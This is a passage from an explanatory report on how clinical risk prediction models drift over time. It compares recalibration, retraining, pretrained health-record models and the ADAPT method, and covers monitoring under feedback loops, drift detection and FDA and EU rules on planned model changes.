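| Five years | 660 | 0.99 |
| Three years | 399 | 0.98 |
| Two years | 273 | 0.97 |
| One year | 134 | 0.93 |

A rough calculation gives the best window for the intercept alone. Suppose the event rate changes by a proportion r each year, and a hospital records m events a year. The average patient in a window of w years is w/2 years old in calendar terms, so the estimated rate is out of date by about r × w/2. Chance adds an error of about 1/√(m × w). The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when

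w = (2 / (m × r²))^(1/3)

If the rate falls by 4% a year, the results are:

| Events a year | Best window | Typical error in the event rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 17% |
| 100 | 2.3 years | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 years | 4% |
| 10,000 | 6 months | 2% |

Estimating 20 weights takes far more events than estimating one intercept, so the best window for the weights is longer than the best window for the intercept. This is the reasoning behind temporal recalibration.

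Short windows are appealing during an epidemic because care changes quickly. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* updated a COVID-19 model on a sliding window of the latest 2,000 patients, a number chosen by combining formulas for the minimum sample size with tests on the data.

A less abrupt option is to keep old records but give them less weight. The Bayesian model in Manchester used a forgetting factor to weight records by date. Weights can also depend on how closely a patient from an earlier period resembles recent patients. Lee and colleagues used this approach in their work on the change of diagnostic codes, but the extra gain was small.

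Elayan and colleagues used simulations to test when old data help a model and when they harm it. They set how much the old and recent patients differed, and their main results used three times as many old patients as recent ones. Old patients helped less when there were more recent ones. When the two groups did not differ, adding the old patients raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 if the total sample was the recommended minimum, but by less than 0.01 if it was four times as large.

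When one predictor's coefficient was 0.9 among old patients and 0.5 among recent ones, updating only the intercept left the calibration slope at 0.75 to 0.81. Updating the slope as well corrected it on average, but the results varied more between samples. Weighting old patients by their resemblance to recent ones gave consistent results across many kinds of change, but added nothing when the old patients were so different that they all received a weight of zero.

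### Retraining on a schedule

Frequent retraining is easiest when outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, studied such a case at a hospital in Perth, Western Australia. Their boosted-tree model uses what a nurse records when a patient arrives in the emergency department to predict whether the patient will need a hospital bed. They trained it on 133,814 visits in 2016 and 2017 and tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They left one version unchanged and retrained others every three or six months.

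| | Never retrained | Every six months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed rates | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Average daily error in number of beds | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the two bed errors for retraining.) About 62 patients a day needed a bed, so retraining cut the error from about 12% of that number to about 6%. Chance could explain the difference between the two retraining schedules, which suggests that retraining twice a year was enough at this hospital.

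The unchanged model ranked patients better in 2018–2023 than in 2016–2017, when its AUROC was 0.860. Comparing the model with its earlier performance would therefore have shown no loss, even though retraining clearly improved it. Ji and colleagues found the same weakness in this kind of check when they scanned insurance claims.

Retraining did not fully stop the drift. The daily bed error grew over the six years for all three versions, even though the retrained models became better at ranking patients. Williams and colleagues point out that each retraining used every record since 2016. By the start of 2023, the latest quarter made up only about 4% of the training data, so a recent change had little influence on the model. They suggest trying different training windows. A simpler remedy, which they did not test, would be to retrain on all the data and then re-estimate the intercept using only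 the latest quarter. A quarter contains about 19,000 visits, enough to estimate the intercept to within about 0.04.

A straight-line year term would probably have predicted poorly here. The share of patients admitted rose from 30.1% in 2016 to 31.3% in 2017. A line through those two points would have reached about 37% by 2022, but the actual share was 28.1% that year and rose to 32.5% in 2023.

### Pretraining on whole health records

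All the methods so far need recent outcomes. Pretraining is instead meant to give a model inputs that stay useful for longer. Developers first train a large neural network on many patients' records, without specifying the outcome they will later want to predict. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) used the records of up to 1.8 million patients from Stanford's hospitals and clinics. They trained the network to predict the codes in a patient's record on one day from those on earlier days. They then used it to summarise each patient's history as 800 numbers, which became the predictors in an ordinary logistic regression. The network's inputs included age and the time between days, but not the calendar date.

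The comparison model was a logistic regression on indicators of which codes each patient had and when. Both models were trained on data from 2009–2012 and tested on patients up to 2021. In the tasks where accuracy declined, AUROC fell after five to nine years by an average of 3% for the pretrained model and 7% for the logistic regression. For admission to intensive care, the falls by 2017–2021 were 3.3% and 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, the pretrained model's AUROC fell more, by 7.3% compared with 4.4% for the logistic regression.

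This result is better than the one Guo and colleagues got in Boston, where none of the training methods they tested for resisting drift reliably beat ordinary training. Some of the network's advantage may come from the broader parent categories the researchers gave it alongside each code, which the simpler model did not get. These categories would soften the effect of the switch to ICD-10 in 2015.

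Larger pretraining sets also gave better results, but they included more recent years, so the study can't separate the benefit of size from that of recency. Calibration was sometimes worse than the simpler model's, so a hospital would still need to recalibrate. The main advantage is that, according to *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, pretrained models of health records need fewer examples with labelled outcomes to adapt to a new task.

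### ADAPT: guarding against a range of possible futures

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, proposed a method called ADAPT that uses past drift to prepare for future drift. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate regression to each past year and to a smaller set of current patients, which gives one set of weights per year.
2. Form mixtures of these sets of weights. Discard the mixtures that predict poorly on current patients whom the researchers have held back from training. The rest represent plausible futures.
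3. Choose the final weights so that the model does as well as possible in the worst of those futures.

Suppose a predictor had a weight of 0.9 in 2014, 0.5 in 2018 and 0.6 in 2020. Mixtures can give it any weight from 0.5 to 0.9. If mixtures that give it a weight above 0.75 do badly on the held-back patients from 2020, the method guards against the weight being anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. The method needs only the fitted weights from earlier years, so a hospital can use it without keeping or sharing the old patient records.

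The researchers tested the method by predicting the risk of a suicide attempt within a year among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston. They also applied the Boston models to patients in Duke University's health system in North Carolina. The table gives average AUROCs, first for models whose training and test years were the same, then for models from earlier years tested on patients from 2020.

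| Method | Same year, Boston | Same year, Duke | Older models in 2020, Boston | Older models in 2020, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| All records up to the training year | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Training year only | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.758 |

Xiong and colleagues also measured ageing by comparing each model's AUROC with that of a model trained in the test year. They expressed the loss as a share of the newer model's AUROC above 0.5. In Boston, ADAPT lost an average of 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight, while the model trained on all earlier records lost 5.1% and 12.1% over the same periods. An existing worst-case method that skips the filtering in step 2 aged slowly over eight years, but only because it was weak from the start, with an average AUROC of 0.730 in the same-year test in Boston.

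The study reports how well the models ranked patients, not whether their predicted risks were accurate. The researchers sampled 20 patients without an attempt for each patient with one, which makes the apparent risk 1 in 21, or 4.8%, whatever the true rate. A hospital would have to correct the intercept before doctors could use the predictions. The method also assumes that future weights will be mixtures of past ones, and the researchers acknowledge that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would need other measures.

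An interaction between the date and a predictor rests on the opposite assumption. A mixture keeps each weight within the range already seen, whereas a straight-line interaction eventually moves it outside that range. ADAPT should therefore do better than the interaction when weights move back and forth, and worse when one moves steadily in one direction.

### Choosing between an update and a year term

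Few studies have compared these methods directly with a year term, so most of the table below is inferred from how the methods work. The exception is yearly recalibration, which did better than a year term at the Manchester heart unit.

| Method | Data it needs | Where it should do better than a year term |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept, or intercept and slope | Recent outcomes, ideally 100 events or more | The event rate moves irregularly and outcomes arrive within months |
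| Temporal recalibration | Dated follow-up, with enough events in a recent window | Long-term risks, when the trend may soon flatten |
| Refitting on a recent window | Enough recent events to estimate every weight | The weights have changed |
| Retraining on all records, or weighting recent ones more | All dated records, with outcomes | The weights are changing and recent events are too few for a refit |
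| Pretrained model | Very many records, and a smaller set with outcomes | Codes and recording habits change, and the hospital predicts several outcomes |
| ADAPT | Fitted weights from several past years and some current outcomes | Weights move back and forth, or old patient records are unavailable |

A year term works better than updating when outcomes take years to occur and the trend is long, steady and well measured, as with cardiovascular disease in England. Updated models, such as QRISK with its moving window, lag behind the trend. A model recalibrated to a window centred on 2015 and used in 2018 will overestimate event rates by 13% if they keep falling by 4% a year.

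Developers can combine the two approaches by estimating the trend from all the data, recalibrating the baseline to the recent window, and using the year term to extend the trend only from 2015 to 2018. This removes the error if the trend continues. If the trend stopped in 2015, the predicted event rates are about 12% too low, a much smaller error than extending the trend from the middle of an older dataset would cause.

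The year must have the same meaning in recalibration and in prediction. Suppose developers recalibrate on patients seen in 2018 but leave the year in the formula fixed at 2010. The new baseline then already includes eight years of decline in event rates. If a doctor later enters 2018, the formula subtracts that decline again, and the predicted rates are 28% too low.

Refitting every year with the date included keeps the extrapolation short, but in a small unit even a short extrapolation may be too uncertain. With Manchester's 92 deaths in three years, the margin of error on the trend was ±0.24 a year on the log-odds scale. Even a model refitted every January predicts for patients about two years after the middle of its three-year window, where the margin is ±0.48, enough to make the odds wrong by a factor of 1.6. An intercept estimated from the same deaths has a margin of only about ±0.2.

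## How are deployed models monitored, and when may they be changed?

Retraining every six months suits a hospital with thousands of outcomes each quarter. Elsewhere, someone has to check whether a model needs updating by comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes while doctors are using it. This is harder than testing a model on old records, because recent outcomes are not yet known and doctors may have changed them by acting on the predictions.

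### Waiting for the outcome

A hospital can check a 30-day prediction after about a month, but checking a ten-year risk takes ten years. Developers can check sooner by looking at an earlier part of the forecast, such as by comparing the events QRISK3 predicts in the first year with those that occur. Few people have an event that soon, so the check needs a very large database, and it can't show whether the predictions for later years are right.

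Another way to save time is to use a substitute for the outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes a system by Coombs and colleagues for AI that reads medical images. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and the system compares them with the AI's predictions at each hospital. Where they disagree, local staff inspect the cases and feed the confirmed outcomes back. The extracted diagnoses can be wrong, so if radiologists adopted a new report template that the language model misread, the imaging AI would seem to have deteriorated. The method also works only for conditions that a report describes soon after the prediction, so it can't help with a ten-year risk.

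### When doctors act on the prediction

A model can look worse than it is when its predictions prompt treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor decides whether to book a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge.

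Suppose the model flags 200 patients, of whom 30% would return to hospital without follow-up, and an appointment cuts that risk by a third. If doctors book appointments for 40% of the flagged patients, 52 of the 200 return, or 26%. If doctors come to trust the model and book appointments for 80%, only 44 return, or 22%. Anyone who tracked the share who return would conclude that the model was getting worse, although the share fell because doctors were using the model more.

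One remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered. Most of them have low predicted risks, so their AUROC or overall error rate can mislead. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that monitoring their calibration can still work if either of two conditions holds.

One condition is that, among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, the doctor's choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the event. The other allows doctors to use information that is not in the record, as long as its effect stays constant. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, doctors may treat those who look sickest, so that only 15% of the untreated patients have the event. If doctors keep choosing in the same way, this five-point gap stays the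 same, so a later rise to 19% among the untreated means that the risk for the whole group has risen by four percentage points.

The second condition can fail as doctors come to trust a model more. If they stop picking out the sickest-looking patients for treatment and follow the model instead, the rate among the untreated will move from 15% towards 20%, though neither the patients nor the model has changed. Trust can also make errors slower to detect, because when doctors treat nearly everyone with a high predicted risk, few untreated patients remain to check those predictions against.

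Randomly withholding the treatment from some patients would remove the bias, but it may be unethical when doctors believe the treatment works. Randomisation is easier to defend for a follow-up appointment of uncertain value than for antibiotics in suspected sepsis. It also leaves other biases in place. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency doctors may be more willing to readmit a patient whom the model has labelled high-risk, so the prediction can be partly responsible for the readmission it predicted.

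### Detecting calibration drift

One research group has built a system that monitors calibration continuously and proposes an update when it worsens. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, applied it to surgery in US veterans' hospitals. It works as follows:

1. The system keeps a calibration curve, which converts each predicted risk into the rate at which such patients currently have the event.
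2. When a patient's outcome arrives, the system moves the curve slightly towards it.
3. For each patient, it records the calibration error, the gap between the predicted risk and the curve.
4. A drift detector called Adwin compares recent errors with older ones and raises an alarm if the average error has grown by more than chance would explain. It ignores improvements.
5. The detector also returns a window of recent patients who reflect the model's current performance.
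6. A statistical test uses this window to choose between keeping the model, correcting its intercept, correcting its intercept and slope, and fitting a curved correction. It prefers the smallest change that helps.

The second step uses a method called online gradient descent. In its simplest form, with the curve's intercept written as a, each outcome changes it by

new a = old a + η × (y − p)

where y is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not, p is the rate that the curve currently gives for that patient, and η sets the speed. With p at 10% and η at 0.01, each patient without the event lowers a by 0.001 and each patient with it raises a by 0.009. If 10% of these patients have the event, the changes cancel out and the curve stays where it is. If only 6% do, a falls by an average of 0.0004 per patient until the curve reaches 6%. The slope changes in a similar way. A larger η follows changes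 faster but also reacts more to chance, so the system adjusts the speed as it goes.

Davis and colleagues trained three random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They followed the models through 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023, once with the system and once without any updates.

| Outcome | Rate in 2013 | Updates in ten years | Years of the updates |
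|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.1% | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |
| Readmission | 9.3% | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |

Without updates, all three models became less well calibrated, and the readmission model's calibration changed most. The readmission rate fell to 7.3% by 2023, so a model that still predicted an average of 9.3% would have predicted 27% too many readmissions. The updates kept the death and pneumonia models calibrated and made the readmission model at least as well calibrated as it was originally.

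After the updates, the readmission model identified a smaller share of the patients who returned to hospital than it had in 2013, probably because recalibration lowered the predicted risks while the threshold for flagging a patient stayed at 8.8%. Anyone who recalibrates a model therefore needs to review its threshold too.

The system also monitored all patients together, and 91% of the operations were on men. If readmissions rose by a third among women and stayed the same among men, the overall rate would rise by less than 3%, which the detector could easily miss. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men but stayed stable for women, and the updates mostly benefited men. Its accuracy, the share of patients it classified correctly, fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and updating did not close the gap.

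This is good evidence that an automatic alarm can keep a model calibrated for a decade across a large health system. It doesn't show that the alarm is better than recalibrating every January, because the alarm was compared only with models that were never updated. In simulations of the same method, most patients in the windows were seen after the drift began, as an update needs.

A single hospital would have to wait much longer for an alarm. A cautious alarm would go off when the gap between predicted and observed events reached three standard errors. If the event rate suddenly fell by 20%, that would happen once the model had predicted about 225 events, which takes a little over two years at a hospital with 100 predicted events a year and about a week in a system with 10,000. The time each outcome takes to arrive adds to these delays.

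The measure that developers monitor also affects how quickly they detect a problem. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the AUROC as a coarse measure that detects problems slowly. A test for overconfident predictions in any group of patients detects problems sooner, but it can raise an alarm over a tiny group or a fault that was there from the start.

### Monitoring the inputs alone

Monitoring only the predictors avoids waiting for outcomes. If a software change leaves the heart-rate field empty, a daily count of missing values will show it the next morning. The same approach could in principle detect slower changes, such as a rise in the number of diagnoses per patient.

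Fernández-Narro and colleagues tested whether changes in the data match changes in a model's performance. They compressed the 61 predictors in their Boston data into three dimensions and estimated how patients were distributed along them in each year from 2008 to 2019. They measured how much these distributions differed between each pair of years and mapped the years so that similar ones lay close together. They made a second map from the performance of their yearly models of death in hospital, placing years close together if the models performed similarly on them.

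A clustering method split the data map into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and the map for recall (the share of deaths that a model identified) into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The two divisions agree on 11 of the 12 years, and the researchers calculated a probability of about 2% for so close a match by chance.

That calculation treats the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other. Any two quantities that change steadily over a decade will tend to split into an early half and a late half, whether or not one affects the other. The study also analysed all the years together retrospectively, so it did not test whether a change in the data comes early enough to serve as a warning. The main conclusions still held when the researchers grouped the years in threes, which avoids relying on the database's approximate dates. The study supports checking old data for breaks before training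 a model, but it is weak evidence for relying on such checks for early warning.

Monitoring only the inputs can't be enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, it would have missed a change in the outcome rate alone, and it would have raised an alarm when the mix of patients changed, even though every prediction was still right.

Monitoring more inputs also produces more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* notes that even with a small error rate, repeated checks on many inputs can cause frequent alerts, which staff then learn to ignore. A hospital that tested 100 inputs every week, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each test, would get about 52 false alarms a year.

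### The spring of 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospitals within weeks, too fast for most outcome-based monitoring. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool built into hospital record software. They aligned the 24 hospitals, from four health systems, by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

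| Weeks from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. But the number of alerts also rose, by 43% between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, which the absence of healthier patients can't explain. The additional alerts must have come from new patients or from changes in those already there.

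The University of Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and some may have been correct because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. They note that even correct alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections.

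Counting alerts reveals a change like this within days, without outcome data. It would have missed the pandemic's effect on the veterans' Care Assessment Needs score, because the predicted risks and the number of flagged veterans stayed almost the same while fewer veterans had the outcome.

Calibration monitoring detected the pandemic's effect on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues ran their method on records from a group of American hospitals, and it raised an alarm during the pandemic for a version of the model that they never updated. A version they retrained continually stayed well calibrated. Nausea and vomiting are unusually easy outcomes to monitor because they appear soon after surgery.

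### Agreeing on changes in advance

A hospital can turn off an alert at once, but a company that sells a model may need a regulator's permission to change it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many risk models as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can check the basis of its advice themselves.

Requiring a new application for every recalibration would discourage companies from keeping models current. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. A manufacturer with such a plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).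 The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a version from December 2024. It also sets out duties on labelling and quality control, and the kinds of change that still need a new application.

For a sepsis model, a plan might allow the company to re-estimate the intercept every three months from the latest 2,000 patients, and to release the new version only if it is better calibrated than the current one on other recent patients. Such a plan would not cover adding a new blood test as a predictor.

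Under the plan, the regulator judges a procedure instead of a single formula. Statisticians have proposed much the same for models that change continually. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021), a commentary, points out that if a model changes after every patient, each version can be tested on only one patient. It therefore recommends validating the whole updating system by recording each prediction before the outcome is known and scoring it afterwards. The Manchester heart surgery study tested its Bayesian model this way.

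A plan for changes does not ensure that anyone notices when a change is needed. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including which signs of deterioration should prompt a response.

The European Union also lets manufacturers agree on changes in advance. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but if the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and EU medical device law has a similar requirement.

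### A fixed formula whose answers change every January

Rules about model changes are awkward to apply to a model that uses the year as a predictor. A 2019 FDA discussion paper defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. A formula with fixed weights meets this definition even if the year is one of its inputs, because the same patient data and year always give the same result.

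The patient's predicted risk still changes with the date. If the hazard ratio is 0.96 per calendar year and the date is entered as a whole year, a person with a ten-year risk of 10.3% on 31 December has a risk of 9.9% on 1 January. In England that would move the person below the statin threshold. A developer who left out the date and lowered the model's baseline event rate by 4% each January would produce the same two numbers, but would have changed the formula and so might need a plan or a new application.

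On a literal reading, then, the rules would be stricter about yearly recalibration than about a year term, even though recalibration has more evidence behind it. Recalibration uses recent outcomes, whereas a year term may depend on a trend that ended a decade earlier. The counterargument is that a reviewer can calculate on the day of the application what a model with a year term will predict in 2035 and ask for a limit, but nobody can calculate in advance what recalibration will do.

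The European definition leads to the same conclusion, because a substantial modification is one that the first assessment did not foresee, and a documented year term is foreseen. The 2021 commentary, however, calls a model that includes calendar time "dynamic", grouping it with models that update themselves. One reason it gives for health services rarely using dynamic models is that a patient's predicted risk may change while the patient's risk factors stay the same.

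A manufacturer could make the regulator's decision easier by stating in the application which years it tested, what year the model will use after the last one tested, and how large a calibration error would lead it to hold the year fixed. Monitoring records would also need to include the year the software used for each prediction. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a gap between predicted and observed events came from a trend that had stopped or from software still entering an old year.

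Some uses need a formula that does not change with the date. Auditors compare hospitals by dividing observed deaths by the deaths a model predicts, and the 2021 commentary cautions that dynamic methods may not suit this purpose. If a year term lowered predicted deaths by 4% a year, a hospital whose patients and death rate stayed the same would see its ratio rise from 1.00 to 1.23 in five years. That rise would be fair in an audit of whether the hospital has kept up with others, but misleading in an audit of whether its care has become worse.
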